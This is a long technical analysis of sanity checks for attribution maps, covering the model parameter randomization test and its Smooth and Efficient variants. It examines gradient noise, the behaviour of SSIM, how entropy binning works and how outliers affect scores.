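A calibrated test needs a measure of how much the model has changed, and for top-down randomization the two obvious measures, accuracy and internal activations, disagree. In Hedström and colleagues' experiment, the first step ruined the model's accuracy, so by that measure a faithful map should have changed almost completely. But the step left the activations intact everywhere except in the last layer, so by that measure most of the map's structure should have remained. Binder and colleagues' arguments about what randomization preserves rely on the activations, whereas the complaint that LRP-z+ gives the same map for a cat and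 a dog concerns the class scores.

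## Noise in attribution maps and the Smooth MPRT

The MPRT has another fault that even a good measure of how much the model has changed would not fix. An attribution map may look different after randomization because the weights have changed, or because the method's maps are so noisy that hardly any two look alike. The similarity score is low in both cases, so a noisy method can do well on the test without depending much on what the network has learned.

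Binder and colleagues began to look into this because two kinds of test ranked attribution methods differently. On the MPRT, Gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients do much better than Guided Backpropagation. The researchers also ran an occlusion test, in which they replaced the 30 image regions that had the highest average attribution, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy and measured how far the network's confidence fell. If a map picks out the regions that matter, confidence should fall quickly. On 1000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the three gradient-based methods.

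The occlusion test also has faults. Blurring patches creates images unlike the training data, and covering regions in a different way would give different numbers. But the test examines the trained network as it is, so such a complete reversal needs an explanation. Binder and colleagues found that layer order explains part of it and noisy gradients explain another part.

### Why gradients behave like noise

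A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant while the same units stay active and jumps when a unit switches on or off. The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth, so in a deep network two images that look identical to a person may lie on different pieces with quite different gradients. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) named this effect gradient shattering in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*.

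They first demonstrated it on networks that map one number to another, so that they could plot the gradient as a curve. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLU units with random weights, and they computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, in which each value is close to the one before. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. The derivative of a 50-layer residual network fell between the two.

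To explain this, Balduzzi and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over all the paths through the network. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, provided that every unit on the path is active. When the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs can therefore correlate only through paths that are active for both. Suppose that half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, as if coin flips decided. Then at every layer, half of the units that are active for one input are also active for the other, and over $L$ layers the correlation is

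$$\text{corr}\big(\nabla f(x), \nabla f(x')\big) = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

For 16 layers this is about 0.000015. Skip connections slow the decay, and the correlation in a plain residual network is $(3/4)^L$. With batch normalization, which rescales the activations at each layer, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ is a factor that scales down the weighted branch of each block. For a 100-layer residual network, the predicted correlation is 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$.

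The coin-flip assumption fits two unrelated images better than two slightly different versions of one image, which have more active units in common. The same path counting gives a correlation of $s^L$ if, at each layer, a fraction $s$ of the units that are active for one input are also active for the other. With 16 layers, the correlation is 0.19 for $s = 0.9$ and 0.85 for $s = 0.99$. The amount of shattering between similar images therefore depends on how far apart they are.

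Balduzzi and colleagues proved their results for networks at initialization and expect shattering to decrease during training. This would limit most uses of the theory, but full randomization in the MPRT produces a network at initialization, so the theory describes the randomized model's gradient maps better than those of the trained model. The proofs also assume fully connected layers. For convolutional networks, Balduzzi and colleagues offer an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They compared the gradients for the images in a batch, using networks of 2 to 50 layers, and found that these gradients lost their common structure as depth increased, much faster in networks without skip connections.

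All of these results compare gradients at different inputs, whereas the speckle in an attribution map is variation between pixels of one image. Either kind of variation can occur without the other, although in practice gradient maps show both. Binder and colleagues expect the noise to carry over from Gradient to Input×Gradient, and to a lesser degree to Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which average many gradients.

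### Why unrelated maps get the best score

For each pair of patches, SSIM multiplies two factors. The first compares the patches' means. The second compares their covariance with their variances, with a small constant $C_2$:

$$\frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

The covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is the only quantity in either factor that depends on whether the two patches have high and low values in the same places. Binder and colleagues hold the means and variances fixed and assume that the covariance is not negative. They prove that the absolute value of the expected SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and that this minimum is no larger than

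$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

The numerator of the second factor grows with $\sigma_{AB}$, so the smallest permitted covariance gives the smallest score. The first factor cannot exceed 1 in absolute value, because $2|\mu_A\mu_B|$ is never larger than $\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2$. For example, if both variances are 1 and $C_2$ is 0.01, the bound is 0.005.

Two maps of independent random numbers have zero covariance, so under these conditions no attribution method can get a better expected score than a random number generator. If negative covariance is allowed, a method could bring the score exactly to zero, but a random map would still be very close. Normalization makes no difference, because dividing both maps by constants leaves a covariance of zero unchanged.

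A faithful, noise-free method whose map changed completely when the weights did would also get a score near zero. A low SSIM shows that two maps are unrelated, but not why. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomizing the model from the amount of noise in the maps, and therefore should not be used to rank methods.

Changing the similarity measure does not help. For Spearman correlation, Binder and colleagues prove the same result with ranks in place of values: if the ranks have non-negative covariance, the lowest possible score is zero, and unrelated maps reach it. (They add that ranks have non-negative covariance exactly when the original values do. This is not true in general, since one extreme pixel can give the two covariances opposite signs, but the theorem does not need it.)

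They also considered the mean squared difference between the maps, for which a higher value means a greater change. Without normalization, this measure rewards any method whose maps have a large variance. After second-moment normalization, the expected squared difference becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A - B)^2\big] = 2 - 2\sigma_{AB} - 2\mu_A\mu_B$$

where the covariance and means now belong to the normalized maps. With non-negative covariance, the maximum is again at zero covariance, and it equals 2 when the means are close to zero. In Binder and colleagues' top-down experiments, Gradient and Integrated Gradients reached values close to 2. They call this conspicuous and suggest that it may reflect a high level of shattering noise. The match is suggestive, but noise-free maps that had changed beyond recognition would also give a value of 2.

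### Averaging the maps before comparing them

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, a poster at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop, Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed removing the noise before measuring similarity. Their Smooth MPRT uses SmoothGrad's method of averaging attribution maps over many nearly identical images. The average should keep what the maps have in common and cancel much of the variation between them.

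The test runs as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the test image and add different Gaussian noise to each copy.
2. Compute an attribution map for every copy with the trained model, always for the same class, and average the $N$ maps.
3. Randomize the layer nearest the input.
4. Compute maps for the same $N$ copies with the damaged model, and average them.
5. Compute the similarity between the two averages.
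6. Randomize the next layer as well and repeat steps 4 and 5, until the whole network is random.

For an attribution method $E$, a trained model $f$ and a model $\hat{f}_l$ with random weights up to layer $l$, the score is

$$\hat{q}_l = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + \eta_i;\, f),\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + \eta_i;\, \hat{f}_l)\right), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

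Hedström and colleagues use SSIM for $\rho$, after second-moment normalization, and recommend $N = 50$. Their definition lists the layers from $L$ down to 1 and calls the order "bottom-down", but their notation and experiments are bottom-up.

The formula for the noise level also seems to contain a mistake. SmoothGrad sets the noise as a percentage of the range of pixel values, so 20 per cent noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.2\,(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$. Hedström and colleagues say they follow this heuristic, but their formula, $0.2/(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$, divides by the range instead of multiplying by it. The two expressions agree if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But ImageNet classifiers usually receive standardized images with a range of about 4.8, for which the formulas give 0.96 and 0.04. The formula for the noise in their SmoothGrad maps is inverted in the same way, which suggests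 a slip in notation, but the text doesn't make clear which value the experiments used. If they used the smaller one, the noisy copies would be almost identical and averaging them would achieve little.

The definition also does not specify whether to take absolute values before or after averaging. Noise with mean zero cancels only if the evaluator averages the signed scores first. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, its average absolute value approaches about $0.8s$, so a map averaged from absolute values partly records how strongly the gradient fluctuates at each pixel. Two models with unrelated gradients could still have similar patterns of fluctuation, for example if both gradients fluctuate most around the edges in the image.

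### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much averaging could help under ideal conditions. Treat every attribution map as the sum of a stable signal with variance 1 and independent noise with variance $v$. Suppose that randomizing the model leaves a correlation of $r = 0.8$ between the two signals, so the method is not very sensitive to the weights. Noise adds to the variance of each map but not to the covariance between them. The observed correlation after averaging $N$ independent draws is therefore

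$$r_{\text{obs}} = \frac{r}{1 + v/N}$$

On a single map, a noisy method with $v = 4$ has an observed correlation of $0.8/5 = 0.16$, and a quiet one with $v = 0.1$ has $0.8/1.1 = 0.73$. The ordinary MPRT would rate the noisy method as far more faithful, even though the signals in both maps respond equally to the weights. With 50 draws, the noisy method's noise variance falls from 4 to 0.08 and its correlation rises to 0.74, while the quiet method's correlation rises only to 0.80.

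| Number of draws $N$ | Noisy method ($v = 4$) | Quiet method ($v = 0.1$) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Averaging 50 draws removes nine tenths of the gap, and most of the improvement comes from the first 20. Both methods then appear about as insensitive as they really are.

### Results on ImageNet

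Hedström and colleagues compared the Smooth MPRT with the ordinary test on the first 1000 images of ImageNet's validation set, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 and seven attribution methods. Both tests randomized the layers bottom-up, so averaging was the only intended difference.

As the theory predicts, the effect depended on the type of method. SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods such as Gradient, Saliency and SmoothGrad, so they did worse on the test. The scores of LRP-z+ and Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. This is good evidence that noise had lowered SSIM for the gradient-based methods and made them look more sensitive to the weights than they are.

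But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell by only roughly a tenth in each network, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. Although Hedström and colleagues correctly describe this as a smaller discrepancy between methods, the methods did not end up as close together as in the worked example.

They also tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies and computed the area under each similarity curve. The area changed steeply up to 50 copies, especially for gradient-based methods, and then levelled off, though it still varied slightly at 300. This supports $N = 50$ as a reasonable compromise with computing time, but they tested no values between 50 and 300, so it is hard to say exactly where the area levels off.

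The large change for SmoothGrad is surprising because each of its maps was already an average over 20 noisy copies. With $v = 4$ in the worked example, such a method would start at 0.67 and have little left to gain. The Smooth MPRT averages these maps over 50 more copies, with a stated noise level twice as high (0.2 against 0.1). Since the change was still large, the 20 copies probably left a good deal of noise, perhaps because they were too similar to each other. Hedström and colleagues also took absolute values for both Saliency and SmoothGrad, so the averaging may have revealed agreement in the size of the scores as well as cancelling noise.

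### Why so much of the gap remains

The worked example makes two generous assumptions, and relaxing either of them leaves a much larger gap. One is that the draws are independent. Noisy copies of the same image share many active units, and so part of the fluctuation in their maps is the same in every copy. Averaging cannot remove this part. If the noise in any two copies has correlation $c$, the observed correlation is

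$$r_{\text{obs}} = \frac{r}{1 + v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{N}\right)}$$

With $c = 0.3$, the noisy method reaches only 0.35 after 50 draws, and unlimited draws would raise it only to 0.36. Its curve would level off well before $N = 50$, with most of the effect of the noise still present. The flat curves in the ImageNet experiment therefore show that more copies would not help, but they do not show that the maps are free of noise. If the experiments used the printed formula for the noise level literally, $c$ would have been high.

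The example also assumes that both methods have the same true sensitivity to the weights. If instead the noisy method's signals correlate at 0.3 after randomization and the quiet method's at 0.8, the observed values on single maps are 0.06 and 0.73, a gap of 0.67. After 50 independent draws they are 0.28 and 0.80, still a gap of 0.52. The remaining gap is real, and a better test should not close it. Sixt and colleagues had found independent evidence that some differences are real, since LRP-z+ maps barely depend on the upper layers of a network.

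The cause could in principle be the randomized model, whose gradients are the most severely shattered. If the noise variance were 4 in the trained model's maps and 100 in the randomized model's, 50 independent draws would raise the correlation from 0.04 to only 0.44. But 300 draws would raise it to 0.69, and Hedström and colleagues saw no substantial change between 50 and 300 copies, so using too few copies is unlikely to be the main reason.

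The choice of statistic may also make the improvement look small. The largest gap depends on only two methods at one stage of the randomization, so it can stay wide while all the other methods move closer together. SSIM is also close to 1 wherever two patches are both almost blank, because the small constants in its formula dominate. A method that leaves large parts of an image blank under any weights therefore gets a high SSIM there, and averaging over noisy copies does not change this.

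The published results do not show how much each of these factors contributed. Repeating the experiment at several noise levels would help, because copies that are further apart share less noise, while real differences between methods should be more persistent. Hedström and colleagues varied the number of copies but not the noise level.

### What the smoothed test evaluates

One objection to the Smooth MPRT is that it evaluates the wrong method. Averaging signed Gradient maps over noisy copies of an image produces a SmoothGrad map by definition, so the Smooth MPRT score for Gradient is the ordinary bottom-up score for SmoothGrad with 50 samples. The test therefore cannot properly compare Gradient with SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the test blurs the distinction between noise-reducing methods and their simpler baselines.

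The same applies to other methods. Captum's *NoiseTunnel* averages the maps of any attribution method over noisy inputs, and according to its documentation, the result is approximately the original method smoothed with a Gaussian kernel. Smoothing can also remove a method's characteristic properties. For example, Input×Gradient normally leaves pixels with value zero blank, but added noise makes black background pixels nonzero, so they can appear on the map.

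If a method has no randomness of its own and ignores the model's weights, it will produce the same map for each noisy copy of the input before and after randomization, so the two averages will be identical. If the averages for such a deterministic method differ, it must depend on the weights, so a pass on the smoothed test is valid for the original method too. High similarity is harder to interpret, because the individual maps could differ a great deal and still have similar averages. Smooth MPRT scores rank the smoothed methods, and the original methods might rank differently.

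Hedström and colleagues raise another objection themselves. Noisiness is arguably a property of the attribution method, so a test that removes it may not represent what people get when they use the method. This objection has merit because, for a fixed image and fixed weights, the gradient is the exact slope of the class score at that point, and the speckle is part of it. The speckle counts as noise only if the explanation is meant to hold for other images that look the same. A doctor who looks at a single Gradient map sees all of the speckle. In the worked example, only a fifth of the variance in the noisy method's map is signal.

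Still, this is not a good reason to let noise improve a method's score. The MPRT is supposed to measure whether a map depends on the weights. Robustness tests already measure how much maps fluctuate between similar images, by changing the input slightly and recording how much the map changes. Someone choosing a method for practical use needs both results, but the ordinary MPRT mixes them by counting noise as sensitivity to the model. The Smooth MPRT removes this advantage without penalizing noise.

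The Smooth MPRT also introduces two settings, $N$ and $\sigma$. $N$ is fairly easy to choose because one can add copies until the result stops changing, although 50 copies require 50 times as many attribution maps. There is no comparable rule for $\sigma$. With too little noise, the copies share most of their fluctuations, and with too much, the object in the image disappears and the trained model receives images unlike any it was trained on. The test also explains the original class for every copy, even if the model would assign some of the copies to a different one.

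Existing practice offers only rough guidance on the settings. MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, defaults to 25 samples and a noise spread of 0.15 for SmoothGrad, while Hedström and colleagues used 20 samples and 0.1 for their SmoothGrad maps. They warn that tuning the settings may not be possible in every field, and give climate data as an example. With photographs, a person can check by eye whether the noisy copies still show the same thing.

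Finally, averaging only helps if a map contains some signal. The average of 50 maps of random numbers is another map of random numbers. If the numbers are centred on zero, second-moment normalization restores their original scale, and two such averages are as unrelated as two of the individual maps. A random number generator would therefore still get a nearly perfect score on the Smooth MPRT.

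## Map complexity and the Efficient MPRT

In the Efficient MPRT, which Hedström and colleagues proposed alongside the Smooth MPRT, an evaluator measures the complexity of each map separately and checks whether it rises when the whole network is randomized. The test no longer rewards random maps, because it does not compare the maps from before and after randomization pixel by pixel. The idea is that a trained network relies on particular features of the image, so a faithful map of it should show more order than a faithful map of a random network, which has learned nothing.

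### How the test works

1. Compute the attribution map $e$ for a test image and a class, using the trained model.
2. Sort the map's values into $B = 100$ bins of equal width and count the values in each bin.
3. Compute the entropy $\xi(e)$ of these counts.
4. Replace the weights of every layer with random ones.
5. Compute the map $\hat{e}$ for the same image and class, and its entropy $\xi(\hat{e})$ in the same way.
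6. Report the relative rise in entropy.

In symbols,

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of values in bin $i$, and $p_i$ is therefore the share of the map's values that fall there. The entropy is 0 if all the values fall in one bin, and $\ln B$, about 4.61 for 100 bins, if every bin holds the same number. A map that fills 10 bins evenly has an entropy of 2.30, and one that fills 50 bins evenly has an entropy of 3.91. If randomization turns the first map into the second, the score is $(3.91 - 2.30)/2.30 = 0.70$, a rise of 70 per cent.

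A positive score means the map became more complex, which Hedström and colleagues count as evidence of faithfulness. A score of zero means its complexity did not change, and a negative score means it became simpler. The lowest possible score is −1, which occurs when the map becomes completely uniform. If the original map is uniform, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

A rise is expected because a trained classifier usually puts most of its probability on one class, while a random one tends to spread it over many, which increases the entropy of the output. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* concludes that the explanation should then carry less information. *Fixing What Is Broken* (2024), an unfinished draft from the same project, states the assumption more strongly, treating the entropy of the explanation as proportional to the entropy of the output.

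### What the test no longer needs, and what it costs

The Efficient MPRT uses only the trained model and the fully random one, so layer order does not matter. Its clearest improvement over the earlier tests is that it no longer favors noisy maps, as pairwise similarity measures such as SSIM do. For example, two independent maps of uniform random numbers both have an entropy close to 4.61, so their score is close to zero, whereas SSIM would rate them as almost completely different.

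The evaluator also doesn't have to normalize the maps first. If the bins run from the smallest value in a map to the largest, the bin for pixel $i$ depends only on

$$\frac{e_i - e_{\min}}{e_{\max} - e_{\min}}$$

and this fraction stays the same if one multiplies the whole map by a positive number or adds a constant to it. Hedström and colleagues call this implicit normalization. They also chose the histogram because it accepts signed scores as they are and works for maps of any size.

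The name "Efficient" refers to the number of maps. VGG-16 has 16 weight layers, so a full cascade needs one map for the trained model and 16 for the damaged ones. The Smooth MPRT multiplies this by the number of noisy copies, 50 in the recommended setting. The Efficient MPRT needs two maps regardless of the network's depth. The last column gives the resulting number of gradient computations for Integrated Gradients, which takes 20 per map with the 20 path steps used in the 2024 experiments.

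| Test | Maps per image | Maps for 1000 images | Gradients per image (Integrated Gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPRT | 17 | 17,000 | 340 |
| Smooth MPRT, $N = 50$ | 850 | 850,000 | 17,000 |
| Efficient MPRT | 2 | 2,000 | 40 |

It might be worth using some of the saved computation to repeat the test, since one random network is only one of many possible draws. With the computation needed for a single ordinary cascade, an evaluator could run the Efficient MPRT with 16 different random networks and average the results. *Fixing What Is Broken* lists variation between randomizations as one possible way to show that the test is less sensitive to noise.

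With only two states, the evaluator cannot detect that a method such as LRP-z+ hardly depends on the upper layers.

### Entropy curves and benchmark results

Hedström and colleagues applied the test to the ten attribution methods described earlier and to a control that fills each map with random numbers between 0 and 1. They used 300 randomly selected ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and 1000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with LeNet, a small convolutional network. The LeNets were trained for 20 epochs and reached accuracies of 98.14 per cent on MNIST and 87.44 per cent on Fashion-MNIST.

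Besides the final scores, Hedström and colleagues plotted entropy after every step of a bottom-up cascade. The curves took quite different shapes in the four tasks. They had expected this, since features such as the skip connections in ResNets affect how randomization spreads through a network, and they gave it as a reason to judge methods only by the two end states. *Fixing What Is Broken* also sets no expected steepness, because steepness may depend on the architecture. This is a sensible departure from ranking methods by how steep their curves are.

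No method reached the limit for completely random maps on any task, even with every layer randomized. No method followed the changes in the model's own output entropy either, which the plots included as a guide to how an ideal explanation might behave. In the final scores, no method was consistently ahead across the four tasks. Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten methods perform poorly in absolute terms, with small margins between them. They suggest that the cause is a gap in complexity, because a network has far more parameters than an attribution map has values.

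The verdict of poor absolute performance seems too harsh, because a good method could not be expected to meet either standard. Only noise spread evenly over its range fills all 100 bins equally and reaches the limit of 4.61 for random maps. For a map of 224 by 224 pixels, noise from a normal distribution has an entropy of about 3.9, because most values fall in the middle bins and leave the outer ones almost empty. Noise from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, has an entropy of only about 3.2. A gradient map could therefore turn into pure noise after randomization and still have an entropy well below 4.61.

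Entropy also depends on image size. The same normal noise on a 28 by 28 map, the size of an MNIST digit, has an entropy of about 4.1, because fewer pixels produce fewer extreme values and the bins cover a narrower range. Even uniform noise falls slightly below the maximum on such a small map, with an expected entropy of about 4.54, because spreading 784 pixels over 100 bins at random fills them unevenly. *Fixing What Is Broken* reports as surprising that uniform random maps did not maximize complexity, and uneven filling would explain a small shortfall.

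The comparison with the model's output has a different problem. Hedström and colleagues compute the output entropy over the classes, with logarithms to base 2. It can reach $\log_2 1000 = 9.97$ on ImageNet but only $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ on MNIST. A map with 100 bins has a maximum of 6.64 in the same units. On ImageNet, therefore, no map could follow the output of a random network to its highest level, and on MNIST a map can easily overshoot it. One can compare the direction of the two curves, but their heights depend on the number of classes and the number of bins. (The base of the logarithm has no effect on the final score, because it cancels in the ratio.)

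### Scores depend on where a map starts

Hedström and colleagues consider it the test's most important advantage that it measures the rise relative to the original entropy, which they expect to make scores more comparable across methods and models. *Fixing What Is Broken* argues in the same vein that different starting points do not bias the result. A little arithmetic suggests otherwise. Since no map's entropy can exceed $\ln B$, the highest score a map can get is

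$$\hat{q}_{\max} = \frac{\ln B - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A map with an initial entropy of 1.5 can score up to 2.07, while one that starts at 4.0 can score at most 0.15. If randomization raises both to 4.3, they score 1.87 and 0.08. The method that produced the first map then appears more than twenty times as sensitive to the weights, although much of the difference comes from the maps' initial entropies.

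This puts methods with noisy maps at a disadvantage, because noise usually spreads the values over more bins and raises the initial entropy. The ordinary MPRT favored noisy maps. The Efficient MPRT removes that advantage but may penalize noise instead, so a low score could mean either that a method is insensitive to the weights or that its map started out too complex for its complexity to rise much. Smoothing a noisy method's maps and measuring the change in its Efficient MPRT score would test this directly. *Fixing What Is Broken* also lists this experiment among its open tasks.

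One possible correction is to divide the rise in entropy by the largest rise possible, $\ln B - \xi(e)$, instead of by the initial entropy. The two methods in the example would then score 0.90 and 0.50, which differ by less than a factor of two. However, the denominator becomes tiny for maps whose initial entropy is close to $\ln B$, so small chance fluctuations in those maps would produce very large scores.

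Relative change also treats rises and falls unequally. A map whose entropy rises from 2 to 4 scores 1, while one whose entropy falls from 4 to 2 scores −0.5. The average score is 0.25, which looks like a modest success although the average entropy has not changed. This matters most for methods whose maps rise in entropy for some images and fall for others. Averaging the entropies before taking the ratio would avoid the problem.

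The draft also sketches a version that divides the map's relative change by the relative change in the model's output entropy. This resembles the calibrated tests discussed earlier, but the relative change in entropy is very sensitive to how confident the model was before randomization. If a ten-class network originally put 99 per cent of its probability on one class and spread the rest evenly, and randomization brought its output entropy to 3.3 bits, the increase would be about 28 times the starting value. At 99.9 per cent, it would be about 225 times. The same change in the map would then score about one-eighth as much in the second case, because of a barely noticeable difference in confidence. The version in the 2024 paper omits this division.

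### Changes that a histogram cannot register

A histogram records which values a map contains but not where they are. Shuffling all the pixels in an attribution map would leave the histogram and its entropy unchanged, so the score would be exactly 0. In a less artificial case, the trained model's map highlights a dog and the random model's map highlights a patch of grass of the same size with the same range of values. The Efficient MPRT would register no change even though the maps highlight completely different things, while SSIM would register nearly the greatest change possible.

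Reversing every sign also leaves the entropy unchanged. It turns all the evidence for a class into evidence against it, but only flips the histogram from left to right, and entropy does not depend on the order of the bins. This limits the benefit of signed scores, although the histogram still separates positive values from negative ones within a map.

A score near zero is therefore ambiguous. It can come from a map that stays the same when the weights are randomized, from random numbers, or from a faithful map whose attributions have moved elsewhere. Hedström and colleagues plan to explore combining the Smooth and the Efficient MPRT. This would identify the unchanged map, the only one of the three with high similarity. But random numbers and the rearranged faithful map both have low similarity and no rise in entropy, so the two tests together still cannot distinguish them. The evaluator would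 also have to look at the initial entropy, which would help only if the faithful map was clearly simpler than noise.

The definition of the test allows other measures of complexity, and toolkits for explainable AI contain several that behave quite differently. DEEL's *Complexity*, a page of software documentation, defines the term by each feature's share of the total absolute attribution:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}$$

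with $a_i$ the attribution of feature $i$. The entropy of these shares is low when a few pixels hold most of the attribution. For a map that gives every one of 50,176 pixels the same positive score, it takes its maximum value, $\ln 50{,}176 \approx 10.8$. The histogram entropy of that map is 0, since all the values fall in one bin. The same map is thus as complex as possible on one definition and as simple as possible on the other. Both definitions agree that a map with a single bright pixel is simple.

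Interpretations of high entropy also differ between toolkits. DEEL treats low values as better because concentrated maps are often easier to interpret. The documentation for xaitk-saliency's *Entropy* metric associates high entropy with complex, detailed information and low entropy with uniform or less informative regions. Under that interpretation, a rise in entropy in the Efficient MPRT would suggest that the random network's map had become more informative. The test relies on the assumption that high entropy in an attribution map means disorder, which does not follow from the entropy formula.

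### Bins, outliers and object size

Hedström and colleagues chose 100 bins because this number worked robustly across their tasks and methods. They acknowledge that other tasks or map sizes may need a different number. *Fixing What Is Broken* listed an analysis of bin counts as future work, but the 2024 paper gives results only for 100.

The number of bins considerably affects the scores. Narrower bins raise the entropy of most maps by roughly the same amount before and after randomization, so the difference between the two entropies stays about the same while the denominator grows. If randomization turns a 224 by 224 map of Laplace-distributed values into one of normally distributed values, the score is about 0.46 with 10 bins (the default for the histogram-based complexity measure in the toolkit PnPXAI), about 0.20 with 100 bins and about 0.12 with 1000. Scores from studies with different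 bin counts therefore cannot be compared. Rankings could also change when margins between methods are small, because exact zeros stay together in one bin however narrow the bins are, so the entropy of a map with many zeros grows more slowly.

Hedström and colleagues tried two statistical rules for choosing the number of bins from the data, Scott's rule and the Freedman-Diaconis rule, but rejected both after inconsistent results in initial experiments. They explain that such rules rest on assumptions, such as normally distributed data, that do not hold for all attribution methods. R Documentation's *Compute the Number of Classes for a Histogram* likewise describes Scott's rule as a choice for a normal distribution. The Freedman-Diaconis rule uses the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. This range is zero in an attribution map that is mostly blank, so the R implementation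 has to use more extreme quantiles instead.

If the number of bins is chosen from the data, the maximum possible entropy varies from map to map. For 224 by 224 maps, Scott's rule gives about 37 bins for uniform noise and about 90 for normal noise. The entropy of the uniform noise then drops to 3.6, below the 3.8 of the normal noise, whereas with 100 bins it was higher. Within a single test, the maps before and after randomization could get different numbers of bins, and part of the score would then reflect the binning rule. A fixed number of bins is arbitrary but avoids this problem.

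Outliers are probably a more serious problem. The implicit normalization is a form of scaling by the minimum and maximum, which Binder and colleagues had criticized in the original test. Here one or two extreme pixels set the width of the bins. Take a map of 50,176 pixels whose values lie evenly between 0 and 1, and change one pixel to a larger value:

| Value of the outlier | Entropy of the map | Score if randomization removes the outlier |
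|---|---|---|
| none | 4.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | about 19,500 |

With an outlier of 100, each bin is one unit wide, so all the other pixels fall into the first bin. The rest of the map is the same in all of these cases. Real maps are less extreme, but Smilkov and colleagues found outliers in gradient maps, so the problem does arise in practice. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, because the random network's map may contain outliers too.

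Clipping the largest values before binning would help, and xaitk-saliency offers this as an option for its entropy metric, but the evaluator then has to choose the clipping range. An alternative is a measure without bins, such as the Gini index, a measure of inequality that the evaluation library Quantus applies to the absolute values of the attributions in its sparseness metric. In the example, an outlier of 100 raises the Gini index only from 0.333 to 0.336. An Efficient MPRT based on this index would have to test for a fall instead of a rise, since disorder makes the scores more equal. It would also ignore the signs of the attributions and, like the histogram, would not detect rearranged pixels.

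Hedström and colleagues name object size as one property of the data that may affect the scores, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose that the trained model's map is zero everywhere except on the object, where its values are spread evenly over the bins. The entropy is about 0.78 if the object covers a tenth of the image and about 2.97 if it covers half. If the random model's map has an entropy of 4.2 in both cases, the scores are 4.4 and 0.42. The score for the small object is ten times as high, although the method has behaved in the same way for both images. The images with the smallest objects could therefore dominate an average over a dataset, and a comparison between datasets would partly reflect how large the objects appear in their images.

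For some methods, blank areas also limit how far the entropy can rise. Input×Gradient leaves black pixels blank because their value is zero. If they make up four fifths of a digit image, at least four fifths of the map stays in one bin under any weights, and its entropy cannot exceed 1.42. GradCAM drops negative values, so its map can become entirely blank if the random network produces only negative values. The entropy is then 0 and the score −1, the worst possible result, even though the map has changed completely.

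Concerns about the task's influence predate the Efficient MPRT. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the tasks in the original 2018 evaluation confounded its results, so they did not fully establish that some methods were insensitive to the model. Hedström and colleagues responded to such findings by using several datasets and architectures. Using several tasks shows how much the results vary between them, but does not remove the effect of object size within any one task.

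### Must a random network have a more complex map?

A better complexity measure might fix the problems with bins and outliers, but the test would still rest on the assumption that a faithful map of a random network has to be more complex. This is doubtful, because a random network is still a definite function of its input. It responds strongly to some pixels and weakly to others, and a faithful map should show which, whether the pattern is complicated or simple.

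A linear model makes a good test case because the correct attribution is known. The Gradient method returns the model's weights, which describe its sensitivity exactly. If the model is randomized by shuffling its weights, which is how Binder and colleagues describe the test, the map contains the same numbers in new places and the Efficient MPRT score is exactly 0. If the trained weights were instead spread evenly over their range and the evaluator drew new ones from a normal distribution, the entropy would fall from about 4.6 to 3.9, giving a score of about −0.15. The Gradient method fails the test in both cases, even though its map follows the weights perfectly.

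A change in the entropy of the output also need not change the entropy of the map. A network with ten classes whose logits are 1 for one class and 0 for the other nine has an output entropy of 3.2 bits, close to the maximum. Multiplying the weights and biases of its last layer by ten changes the logits to 10 and 0 and lowers the output entropy to less than 0.01 bits. The gradient of each logit becomes ten times as large, which leaves the histogram of a Gradient map, and therefore its entropy, unchanged. The proportionality in *Fixing What Is Broken* therefore cannot hold in general, at least for maps that explain logits.

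A random network can also produce orderly maps, as Adebayo and colleagues showed with a calculation for a single random filter. If the random network responds mainly to edges, a sparse map of edges is faithful, and a method that returned a more disordered map would score better on the Efficient MPRT even though it described the network less accurately.

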